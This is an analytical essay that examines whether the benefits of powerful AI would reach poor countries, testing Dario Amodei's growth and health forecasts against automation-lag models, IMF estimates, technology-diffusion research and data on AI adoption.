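# Who would share in the benefits of AI? The distribution and opt-out objections to Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

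## What the essay says about poor countries and people who refuse AI

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is an essay on how artificial intelligence could improve human life. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The essay covers physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work. Most of it concerns what AI might invent. In the third part, on economic development, Amodei discusses who would get the inventions and addresses two objections to his forecast. The distribution objection is that AI's benefits may go mainly to rich countries and rich people. The opt-out problem, Amodei's term, is that some people may refuse AI-enabled benefits and fall further behind as a result.

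Amodei set out to describe what could happen if everything goes right with AI, so he put the dangers to one side. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, calls that earlier picture the dream of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. The objection that AI may prove catastrophic therefore addresses a different subject. The distribution objection is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if the technology works and nobody misuses it.

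Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience but describes himself as "an informed amateur" in economic development. He also warns that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer, and it works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. It runs as millions of copies, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, but that it could also take much longer. His forecast covers the five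 to ten years after the system exists, whenever that is.

The essay's central question is how much those geniuses could change in that time, and Amodei's answer lies between two extremes. He does not expect the world to transform in days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that shortages of data and social obstacles would make extra intelligence almost useless. To judge the cases in between, he borrows the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of labor, land or capital adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, the returns to intelligence are how much better or faster a task gets done when someone applies more intelligence to it.

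Amodei names five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. First, some processes in the outside world take a fixed amount of time, and a cell culture grows no faster for a more intelligent researcher. Second, data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vast increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. Fourth, humans impose constraints through laws, clinical trial rules, habits and the behavior of governments. Fifth, the laws of physics set absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by developing a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals.

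Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that returns to intelligence are high in biology because a small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the major discoveries, and because many discoveries could have been made years earlier. For example, the gene-editing technique CRISPR derives from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing.

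Amodei is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent things, because human constraints and intrinsic complexity greatly limit what it can do in an economy. He is somewhat skeptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could ever know enough to run an economy without markets. In a footnote he records a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggests that firms such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. Even if an AI could solve the problem, Amodei thinks governments will not and should not hand it their economic policy. Corruption adds to the difficulty, because corruption and poverty each make the other worse. Much of what worries Amodei about poor countries is covered by what economists call absorptive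 capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to put a new technology to productive use.

Amodei is still hopeful, because humanity has eradicated diseases and many countries have gone from poor to rich. He considers it clear that the decisions behind these successes benefited greatly from intelligence, so AI could probably make such decisions better than people do now. This argument is weaker than the one he makes for biology. The success of some countries shows that good policy matters, but not that other countries stayed poor because nobody could work out what good policy would be. A government may know what would help and have its own reasons for not doing it, as Amodei's remarks on corruption suggest.

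### Health, and access within rich countries

Amodei writes that if AI made rich countries richer and healthier while doing little for poor ones, "we should view that as a terrible moral failure".

He is perhaps most optimistic about avoiding this in health. He considers 5 to 10 years a reasonable time for "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. He suggests that a good goal would be for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than the developed world is today, even if it still trails. His evidence comes mostly from eradication campaigns, which have eliminated smallpox and, by his count, reduced polio and guinea worm to fewer than 100 cases a year. AI could improve the epidemiological models and logistics that such campaigns rely on, and new biology could make delivery simpler. A one-time malaria vaccine is easier to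 distribute than a treatment needed for each infection, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry a disease may spare health workers from reaching every patient.

The 50% is difficult to check, because Amodei does not say what it is half of. The figure would differ depending on whether it measures treatments available, patients reached or years of life gained. It is also bold, because the cures would have to be both invented and delivered within the same five to ten years. The adoption lag (the number of years by which one country trails another in using a technology) would therefore have to be very short for anything that researchers discover late in the period. The eradication campaigns are a favorable sample, because they dealt with infectious diseases that a central program could attack with a few standard tools. Amodei also expects AI to eliminate most cancer, partly through treatments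 adapted to the genome of each tumor, which a health service has to provide one patient at a time.

Amodei also thinks AI could help poor countries by bringing about a second Green Revolution, another large rise in crop yields like that of the 20th century, and by making climate change far cheaper to limit. He gives no figures for either hope.

Amodei also acknowledges the worry that, within countries, longer lives or drugs that sharpen the mind will be "only for the rich". He is more optimistic about this kind of inequality, especially in the developed world, because markets tend to bring down the price of valuable technologies, as happened with cell phones, which began as a luxury. Governments in rich countries are also more responsive to their citizens and better able to run universal programs. He expects citizens to demand access to anything that improves life so radically, though he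 adds that such demands may not succeed. By his own account, poor countries have less of these advantages, so his reasons give little cause for optimism about a poor country where a small elite gets the new medicine and everyone else waits.

Amodei considers inequality of wealth a harder problem than access to treatments. He expects people to keep earning in the short run because they will do the parts of each job that AI cannot. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and so cheap that the present economic system will no longer make sense. A universal basic income might then be part of the answer, though he suspects only a small part, and he admits he has no clear solution.

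As for the opt-out problem, it concerns him in rich and poor countries alike, but he suspects that it will peter out over time.

Amodei assigns responsibility for this to many groups. He says AI companies and policymakers in the developed world "will need to do their part" to see that poor countries are not left out. Better health will also take a huge effort from philanthropists and political advocates, he says, and "all of us" must work for faster growth. He sets no budget or deadline for any of these duties and names no institution to carry them out. He comes closest to describing a mechanism in his section on geopolitics, which proposes that a coalition of democracies offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition.

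### The growth arithmetic

Amodei is "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could produce catch-up growth, which is faster growth in a poorer country that narrows its income gap with richer ones. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and Amodei credits planners who used a few key policies, such as promoting exports. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed that record if governments chose to use them. He adds a second 10% from new technology spreading by itself, as cell phones did in sub-Saharan Africa, and from the higher productivity of healthier workers. He calls the total, 20% a year across the developing world, a "dream scenario" and "not what happens by default". He also concedes that automation may make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialized, a problem he leaves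 to economists and policymakers.

Amodei's calculation of the 20% figure is open to question. East Asia's 10% growth came from all causes, including any gains from adopting foreign technology. He attributes a full 10% to good decisions alone, then counts the spread of technology again.

Amodei claims that 20% yearly growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per capita in 5 to 10 years. GDP per capita is the value of a country's yearly output divided by its population, and Amodei puts it at about $2,000 for sub-Saharan Africa. Growth of 20% a year would multiply that by 2.49 in five years and by 6.19 in ten, giving about $4,980 or $12,400. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China* lists $12,951 for 2023, the last full year before Amodei wrote. His claim is therefore nearly right for ten years, about 4% short, but far off for five, since reaching China's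 level that soon would take growth of about 45% a year.

Even the ten-year figure depends on generous assumptions about the starting point and population growth. GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa was $1,681 in 2023 and $1,533 in 2024, down from $1,907 in 2014, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita* series (in current dollars, so exchange rates account for some of the movement). Population matters because Amodei's 20% is a rate of GDP growth, while his target is GDP per person. Portugal Global's *Sub-Saharan Africa continues to dominate the list of poorest countries*, a note from Portugal's trade agency, puts the region's population growth at over 2% a year. If total GDP grows by 20% and population by 2.5%, income per person grows by only about 17%.

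| Starting income per person | What grows by 20% a year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (Amodei's figure) | GDP per person | $4,980 | $12,400 |
| $2,000 (Amodei's figure) | Total GDP, with population growing 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| $1,533 (World Bank, 2024) | GDP per person | $3,810 | $9,500 |
| $1,533 (World Bank, 2024) | Total GDP, with population growing 2.5% | $3,370 | $7,400 |

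Amodei expects the same growth to lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current income of the United States, which he gives as about $75,000 per person. A country growing 20% a year would need to start at about $12,100 per person to reach that level in ten years. China's income is already close to $12,100, but a country with half of China's income would fall well short of $75,000 in that time.

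The comparison with China treats China's income as fixed, but the distribution objection is about the gap with the richest countries, which will be growing too. On Amodei's round numbers, the average American income is about 37 times the average in sub-Saharan Africa. On the 2024 figures, with $84,534 in the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*, it is about 55 times. The United States is a frontier economy, meaning it already uses the most productive technology. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts growth in GDP per capita at the frontier at about 2% a year since 1900. The latest American figure is close to that, at 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*. If the United States keeps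 growing at 2% a year while income per person in sub-Saharan Africa grows at 20% a year, the 37-fold gap shrinks to about 7-fold in ten years.

But if AI transformed Africa, it would probably also raise American growth above its rate of the past century, and Amodei expects it to. Business Today (2026) reported that at a summit in India in February 2026, he wondered whether AI could bring growth in the 10% range to the developed world. He raised the possibility of 20 or 25% for India, according to The Pioneer's *Benefits of AI to be bigger for global south, India*, and admitted that this "sounds absurd". If the United States grew at 10%, the gap after ten years of the dream scenario would still be about 16-fold.

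In dollars, the gap between American and African incomes widens in both cases, from $73,000 per person to about $79,000 after ten years if American income grows by 2% a year, or to about $182,000 if it grows by 10%. African incomes would have to grow by 20% a year for about 22 years to catch up in the first case and about 42 years in the second.

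## What economic models say about poor countries catching up

Poor countries that grew quickly in the past usually had cheap labor to offer. In a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what would replace it. Patel argued that poor countries catch up because they have underused workers, whom investors can employ by bringing in capital and know-how from richer countries. He said this would stop working if labor no longer limited production, and asked whether the hope was then to rely on philanthropy from whoever gets rich from AI.

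South Korea is the standard example of what would be lost. Its GDP per capita was $67 in 1953 and about $33,000 in 2020, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary. Korean firms started with textiles in the 1960s and moved on to heavy industry and then electronics. Low wages made the first exports competitive, profits from each stage helped pay for the next, and workers who had learned quality control in export factories took their skills to other firms. AI could block this route by making factories too expensive for a poor country to build and by reducing the number of workers who learn skills in them.

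Several African governments had hoped to skip factories and instead export services such as call centers and data entry, but AI can automate these even sooner than factory work. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), a former development economist who now works on AI safety, considers that route no longer viable. Tadepalli also thinks people overrated it, because India's success with services was never evidence that other countries could do the same.

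### Amodei's reply to Patel

Amodei said that philanthropy should play some role, but that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested building data centers in Africa, as long as China does not own them. He also expects AI to produce many new biotech companies and wants some to start in the developing world. People will still help found these companies and supervise the AI models during the transition, so some of those people should be in poor countries.

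This reply names industries that might come to poor countries but does not explain why they would. Low wages gave investors a reason to build a factory in South Korea instead of the United States. A data center employs few people, so its owner needs a different reason, such as cheap power. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper on AI in sub-Saharan Africa, reports that Microsoft and the technology company G42 have announced a $1 billion data center campus in Kenya that will run on geothermal energy.

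Few countries in the region can make a similar offer. About half the region's people lack reliable electricity, and 78% of its firms report routine power cuts. Schindler and colleagues calculate that hosting just 0.5% of the world's AI data center capacity by 2035 would take extra power equal to about 10% of the region's 2023 generating capacity. They add that data centers could also help, because a large, steady customer can persuade investors to finance new power plants and longer grids. Whether the neighbors gain depends on the contracts, because a data center that brings no new generating capacity takes electricity from other users.

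The drug companies would need scientists and investors. Enrollment in higher education is about 9% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 40% worldwide. Africa received about $2.2 billion in venture capital in 2024, and 84% of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

Amodei's reply is also hard to reconcile with what he said earlier in the interview. He worried more about the developing world than about rich countries because "we don't have functioning markets" there, and he said that delivering medicine to poor countries would not happen on its own. But new industries depend on functioning markets at least as much as medicine does. He also limited the role of human founders and supervisors to the transition, so Patel's question remains open for the period after it.

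### A model of delayed automation

In August 2026, Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants to accelerate catch-up growth, published a model of what happens to poor countries if AI speeds up growth in rich ones first. He presented the results in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) and the mathematics in a technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026).

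In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes, each of which can be done by a person or a machine. A firm switches a task to a machine once the machine's cost (its rental price divided by its productivity) is no higher than the worker's (the wage divided by the worker's productivity). AI steadily lowers the cost of machine work, so machines take over the easy tasks first and the harder ones later.

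If machines do a share f of all tasks, the economy's output Y is:

Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is the amount of capital (machines and equipment), L is the number of workers and A is how productive each worker is. In the equation, capital is spread evenly over the tasks machines do, and workers are spread evenly over the rest. Every task is necessary, so a factory that doubles its robots but keeps the same staff will not double its output. As f approaches 1, the workers' part of the equation drops out and output becomes proportional to capital. Machines can then produce more machines without more workers, and growth can become very fast.

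Economists broadly accept this last step as theory. In their research review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2026) conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. The size of the increase is much less certain. Latham-Proença uses a growth rate of 18% a year, from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Each year in their fully automated economy, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output, people invest 56% of that output, and 10% of the capital wears out (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18). Latham-Proença calls this rate a benchmark, not a forecast. In his central case, annual growth in rich countries rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years.

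Poor countries go through the same change later, partly because their wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000 and the employer would lose $48,000. Machines are also more expensive to use in poor countries, which have higher interest rates, less foreign currency, less reliable power and fewer engineers. The model combines all of this into one adoption lag:

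D = h × log2(relative cost disadvantage)

D is the lag in years, and h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine costs to labor costs in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. The logarithm is the number of times machine costs must halve to cancel out that disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

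The wages in the robot example differ by a factor of 32.5, which by itself would give a lag of 15 years. But wages exaggerate the difference in what the same work costs, because, as Latham-Proença points out, an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also process fewer accounts. He settles on a lag of ten years, mainly because of how long earlier technologies took to reach poor countries and become heavily used there, though he takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

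The formula leaves out another cause of delay, which is that AI automates office work before physical work. Banking, law and software make up much more of the American economy than of Mali's, where farming and mining matter more. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren uses Amodei's concept of returns to intelligence and expects these returns to be lower in poor countries, which have smaller knowledge sectors, fewer digital records and less of what AI needs to be useful.

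### What a ten-year delay costs

In the central case, full automation raises growth by 16 percentage points, from 2% to 18%. Latham-Proença calculates the effect of getting this boost ten years late by comparing two paths for the same group of developing countries, one with the delay and one without. From year 25 on, when both paths have the full boost, the ratio between their incomes is e^(0.16 × 10) = e^1.6, or about 4.95. The delay therefore leaves income at about one fifth of what it would have been.

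People in the delayed countries still become much richer. They start at $4,200 per person, the average for low- and middle-income countries outside China. Under the central settings, the equations give about $22,000 per person after 25 years with the delay and about $108,000 without it.

The gap with rich countries grows by a similar amount. Ordinary growth in the model is 2.5% a year in developing countries and 2% in rich ones, and the ratio between their incomes rises about 4.4-fold over 25 years. The 37-fold gap between American and sub-Saharan African incomes would become about 160-fold, whereas it would shrink in Amodei's dream scenario. Even this projection is optimistic for the region, where GDP per person fell by about 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024.

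The timing is an even bigger problem for Amodei's five-to-ten-year forecast. If the automation wave starts when powerful AI does, a ten-year lag means developing countries would keep growing at 2.5% a year for that entire period. Even later, their growth in the model never reaches 20%. It reaches 18.5% at most, and only after full automation.

The result depends heavily on full automation, which is a strong assumption. If machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do, growth in rich countries rises by 5.7 percentage points to 7.7%, instead of to 18%. Income would then be about 1.8 times as high without a ten-year delay as with one, rather than five times as high.

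| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Final growth in rich countries | Income ratio, 5-year lag | Income ratio, 10-year lag | Income ratio, 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2.2 | 4.95 | 25 |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

In the model, very fast automation is unlikely to come with a very long lag, because a faster fall in machine costs shortens both the time automation takes and the lag.

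Many economists expect less growth than any row of the table shows. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but call economic growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% more reasonable for advanced economies. At that rate, AI would add only two or three percentage points to annual growth, and a ten-year delay would cost a poor country about 18 to 26% of its income. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute at Amodei's own company, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) get American growth of 15% a year by 2030 in their extreme scenario, but AI adds less than half a percentage point in their modest one.

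Latham-Proença concedes that his main point matters much less if robots cannot do most physical work. Poor countries could then specialize in physical goods for export, because they have many young workers. The low-wage route would stay open, and Patel's objection would be much weaker. The worst outcome for poor countries requires robots that are both capable and cheap.

### Countries that never catch up

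Rasmus Andersen, who writes the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that a draft of the Coefficient Giving post was too optimistic in assuming that every poor country eventually automates as fully as the United States, after a fixed lag. Many countries never completed earlier technological changes. Britain was about 5 times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today, and much of the world still lacks full electrification. The few countries that did catch up used low wages to break into export markets and reinvested what they earned. Andersen argued that catching up becomes even less likely if AI closes off that path.

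Latham-Proença agreed that his assumption is probably too optimistic. He replied that giving poor countries a lower limit on automation would only strengthen his case for helping them, and that he had wanted to keep the model simple.

The reply is fair, but the change would also affect whether the gap keeps growing. With a pure delay, the gap stops growing once the poor country has the full boost. If rich countries automated everything and poor countries stopped at half, their growth rates would differ by about ten percentage points indefinitely, and every further decade would multiply the gap by about 2.8. Latham-Proença values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in income, but that figure assumes the countries will eventually get the full boost. For a country stuck halfway, removing the obstacle would matter more than saving a year.

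The model could also be too pessimistic. It leaves out trade, migration and capital flows between countries, and AI may make adoption easier. For example, a Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough engineers might manage with an AI model's help. Latham-Proença considers this a reason for hope but doubts that it outweighs the cost of machines and the lack of power and skills. Nothing in the model would close the gap after year 25, but he thinks the gap could close if AI's boost to growth fades, or if later growth comes from ideas that poor countries can copy for free.

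### The IMF's much smaller numbers

Schindler and colleagues estimate that, under present conditions, AI will raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by a total of 0.2% over ten years, compared with about 1% in Europe. For each sector, they multiply three quantities: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that use it, and the cost it saves on each task. The first two are low in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 77% of jobs have little exposure to AI and fewer than 10% of people use it.

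Higher productivity also encourages investment, which brings the total gain in GDP to 0.4%. (*Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now*, an IPS article by three of the paper's authors, gives the GDP gain as 0.2%, but in the paper that is the gain in productivity.) In a second scenario, governments improve electricity, internet access and skills, adoption speeds up, and AI spreads to farming and other sectors. Productivity then rises by 2.1% and GDP by 4% over the decade, or about 0.4 percentage points a year.

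By the end of the decade, these gains would add about $8 and $80 to a yearly income of $2,000. Amodei's 20% annual growth would add more than $10,000.

Most of the difference comes from what each forecast assumes AI can do. Schindler and colleagues start from an index, first published in 2021, that compares AI's abilities with those each job requires. The index predates the systems Amodei is writing about, and it rates most farming, manufacturing and construction work as barely exposed to AI. They present the 0.2% as describing present conditions, not as a forecast of the technology's potential. Their method also treats AI as savings on existing tasks, which raise output once. In Latham-Proença's model, machines also do physical work and help make more machines, so the growth rate itself rises.

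Amodei must also assume that poor countries adopt AI with almost no delay and that their governments follow its advice. Neither the IMF paper nor Latham-Proença's model supports this. Their estimates of AI's eventual effect differ enormously, but both project that AI would add half a percentage point or less to a typical poor country's annual growth in the first ten years.

### Buying the machines

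In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, an October 2026 post signed Rafael Proenca, Latham-Proença argues that if growth comes from machines, poor countries should do everything they can to get more of them. He says governments should find out what stops their firms from investing in AI-enhanced equipment and remove those obstacles. Firms that upgrade would earn more and could invest again. Tadepalli, who calls this the most optimistic strategy he knows of, gives self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples of such equipment. He likes that a country can import machines quickly, whereas education takes many years to pay off.

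Poor countries would have difficulty paying for foreign equipment. They used to buy it with dollars earned from exports, which also gave their firms a bigger market and demanding customers to learn from. Latham-Proença expects automated factories in rich countries to take much of that business. He also expects AI to make investment more profitable in rich countries, drawing capital there and raising interest rates for poor ones. He describes the result as a poverty trap, in which too little investment one year leaves too little income to invest the next.

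Higher interest rates could hurt poor countries even before they buy any robots. Tadepalli warns that governments already struggling with their debts may have to default as borrowing gets more expensive, though he admits that international macroeconomics is not his strength. Under the machine strategy, some of these governments would be borrowing more just as rates rise. David Grigorian addresses the same shortage of money in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. He thinks governments with high debts should avoid costly AI industrial policies and concentrate on better governance and on conditions that let businesses use AI productively.

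A country could also raise the money at home. East Asian governments did this by making people save at very low interest rates, so that businesses could borrow cheaply. Those businesses then hired many workers, whose wages spread the gains without much need for redistribution. Tadepalli points out that machines would not spread the gains this way, so governments would have to tax and redistribute the income before most people saw any benefit. He is fairly confident that the United States would redistribute enough, but less confident that developing countries would.

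Tadepalli's deeper worry is that governments may lose their reason to look after their people. Once farms are automated, a ruler can treat farmers worse because he no longer needs them, and a state that no longer depends on its workers may stop paying for their schools. This is speculation, and Tadepalli says his views on the subject are worth very little. But it shows a weakness in the machine strategy, which could raise GDP per capita and still leave most people poor.

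## Who gets new technology in poor countries, and who has undertaken to widen access

Amodei writes that cell phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa because people bought them, with no need for philanthropy. He hopes that drones, better building materials and new energy technology will spread the same way. Cell phones are a good example of how technology can reach poor countries, but a weaker example of how it can bring growth, because a country can have a technology for years and still make little use of it.

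### Arrival and use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces the use of 25 technologies from the past 200 years, from spinning machinery to the internet, in 139 countries. It measures how the use of each technology grew over time relative to the size of the economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but late adoption shifts a curve to the right and sparing use shifts it down. Comin and Mestieri use the rightward shift to estimate the adoption lag, counted from the year of invention, and the downward shift to estimate how intensively a country uses the technology.

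They found that technologies now arrive much sooner than they used to, and that the delay has shrunk most in poor countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use those technologies has widened.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag after invention | Use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
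| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Fertilizer | 1910 | 43 years | 38% |
| Cell phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Cell phones did better than tractors on both measures, so Amodei chose a favorable example. Even so, a tenth of countries used phones at about 16% of the Western level or less. These percentages are already adjusted for poorer countries buying less of everything. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain the remaining gap, but they mention possible causes such as too few roads for cars and trucks, poor access to credit, and interest groups that use politics to hold back a technology.

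The gap in use has contributed to the gap in income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of the increase. In the 19th century, much of the effect came from technologies reaching non-Western countries slowly, while in the 20th it came from those countries using them less once they arrived.

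This evidence counts against the model of delayed automation, in which poor countries get everything rich countries have, ten years later. In Comin and Mestieri's equations, a country that makes little use of a technology does not catch up by waiting. The evidence fits Rasmus Andersen's objection that many countries never complete a technological change better than it fits a pure delay.

Albert Schram made a harsher criticism in *The AI Development Fallacy* (2024), a month after Amodei's essay appeared. He argued that smartphones and internet access had spread to the remotest parts of the global south with "vanishingly little impact" on productivity, growth or living standards, and he blamed missing infrastructure, poor education, weak institutions and unequal power. He cited no studies of mobile technology, though, and on living standards the evidence is against him.

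That evidence comes from mobile money, which lets people without a bank account send and store money by phone. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a review of the development literature by the research organization Rethink Priorities, reports that access to the East African service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped households keep up their spending after a shock. The evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Most people used their accounts for payments and did not build up capital.

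Schram is therefore wrong that phones did little for the poor, but he has a better case on growth. Amodei uses phones to show that ordinary people can get a new technology without charity, and to support his dream scenario, in which technology spreading by itself contributes 10% annual growth. The evidence on mobile money supports only the first claim.

### Who uses AI now

AI has also arrived quickly so far. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its researchers start from anonymized data on the use of Microsoft's products, then adjust for differences in devices, internet access and population. The method covers 147 economies, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP.

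The latest figures are for the second quarter of 2026, when 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data. The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
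| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft (2026) describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is. The ratio between the two rates has barely moved, however, because use is growing at nearly the same relative pace in both groups. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early 2025 level in late 2028, which puts it three to four years behind. (This is a rough estimate, since the earlier figures cover half-years and the later ones quarters.)

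A lag of three to four years is much shorter than the ten years in the automation model, but chatbots are easier to adopt. Anyone with a phone and a connection can try one, whereas automating a factory takes machines, engineers and steady power. Microsoft's measure also counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with AI all day, so it reveals little about intensity of use, where Comin and Mestieri found the larger problem.

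AI use in the poorest countries is lower than the average for the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap grows sharply where GDP per capita is below $20,000, and that fewer than 10% of people use AI in some of the least developed countries of Africa and Asia. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing they would need to use it. Language is a separate obstacle. Use is low in Malawi and Laos even after allowing for income and internet access, because AI developers have less text in the languages people speak there. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists Russia, Iran and parts of China as places where the estimates are less certain.

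The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools built for a particular task. They work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, so they can help people who have little electricity or internet access. The Bank says AI is already speeding up medical screening, improving weather forecasts for farmers and helping teachers prepare lessons. But it warns that countries have to adapt such tools to local languages, data and institutions, not just import them.

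Earlier research by Rethink Priorities found that weather forecasts sent by text message raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%, though the typical gain was smaller. Small AI also has limited reach for now. EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. Better forecasts and lessons would be worth having, but their benefits would fall far short of 20% annual growth.

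### How long medicine takes

Amodei's forecast that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years leaves little time for delivery. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the American or European regulatory process at seven to eight years. A drug that entered the process on the day powerful AI arrived would come out with two or three of the ten years left. A health service in a poor country would then have to approve it, pay for it and get it to patients.

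He wants to shorten the process. For example, regulators could accept AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic instead of requiring tests on several animal species, and they could allow smaller trials for drugs with larger effects. These reforms would help everyone, but they would not shorten the second stage, getting the drug from a rich country to a poor one.

In Comin and Mestieri's data, countries adopted heart surgery an average of 13 years after its invention, kidney transplants after 14 years and liver transplants after 19. Each estimate covers only 16 to 24 countries, probably not including the poorest. A pill should spread faster than surgery, which needs hospitals and specialists, and a single-dose vaccine should spread faster still. This makes Amodei's hopes for malaria more plausible than his hopes for personalized cancer treatment.

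Amodei notes that many existing health interventions still have not been applied everywhere. People in poor countries go without treatments that doctors elsewhere have used for years, so inventing more treatments does not solve the problem by itself. AI could also help with delivery, and he hopes that AI-accelerated efforts would be more effective than even today's best health charities. Rethink Priorities is more cautious. It expects diagnostic tools, such as AI that reads scans for tuberculosis, to extend specialist skills to places without specialists, but those places still need trained workers and reliable supplies. It advises funders to pay for the tool and the delivery system together.

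Access also depends on which drugs companies develop. Neglected tropical diseases make up about 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. AI could shorten the search for treatments, which might otherwise take decades. But it would not raise patients' incomes, so Rethink Priorities expects companies to keep using AI on more profitable diseases unless someone subsidizes the research or promises to buy the resulting treatments.

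### Governments as the obstacle

The Rethink Priorities report's larger argument is that AI may be best at solving problems other than the ones that keep countries poor. Development economists disagree about why countries stay poor. Some emphasize geography, including tropical disease, heat and poor soil. Others emphasize institutions, meaning whether a country's rules protect people who invest and limit what the powerful can take. A third group emphasizes whether workers move from farms into factories that export.

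AI can help most with the problems of geography, since vaccines and drought-resistant crops address disease and drought directly. The models of automation suggest that it threatens the factory route to development. Its effect on institutions depends on who is in charge. A competent and honest government could use it to collect taxes, detect fraud and monitor land use, but a corrupt one could buy the same tax software and still excuse its friends from paying.

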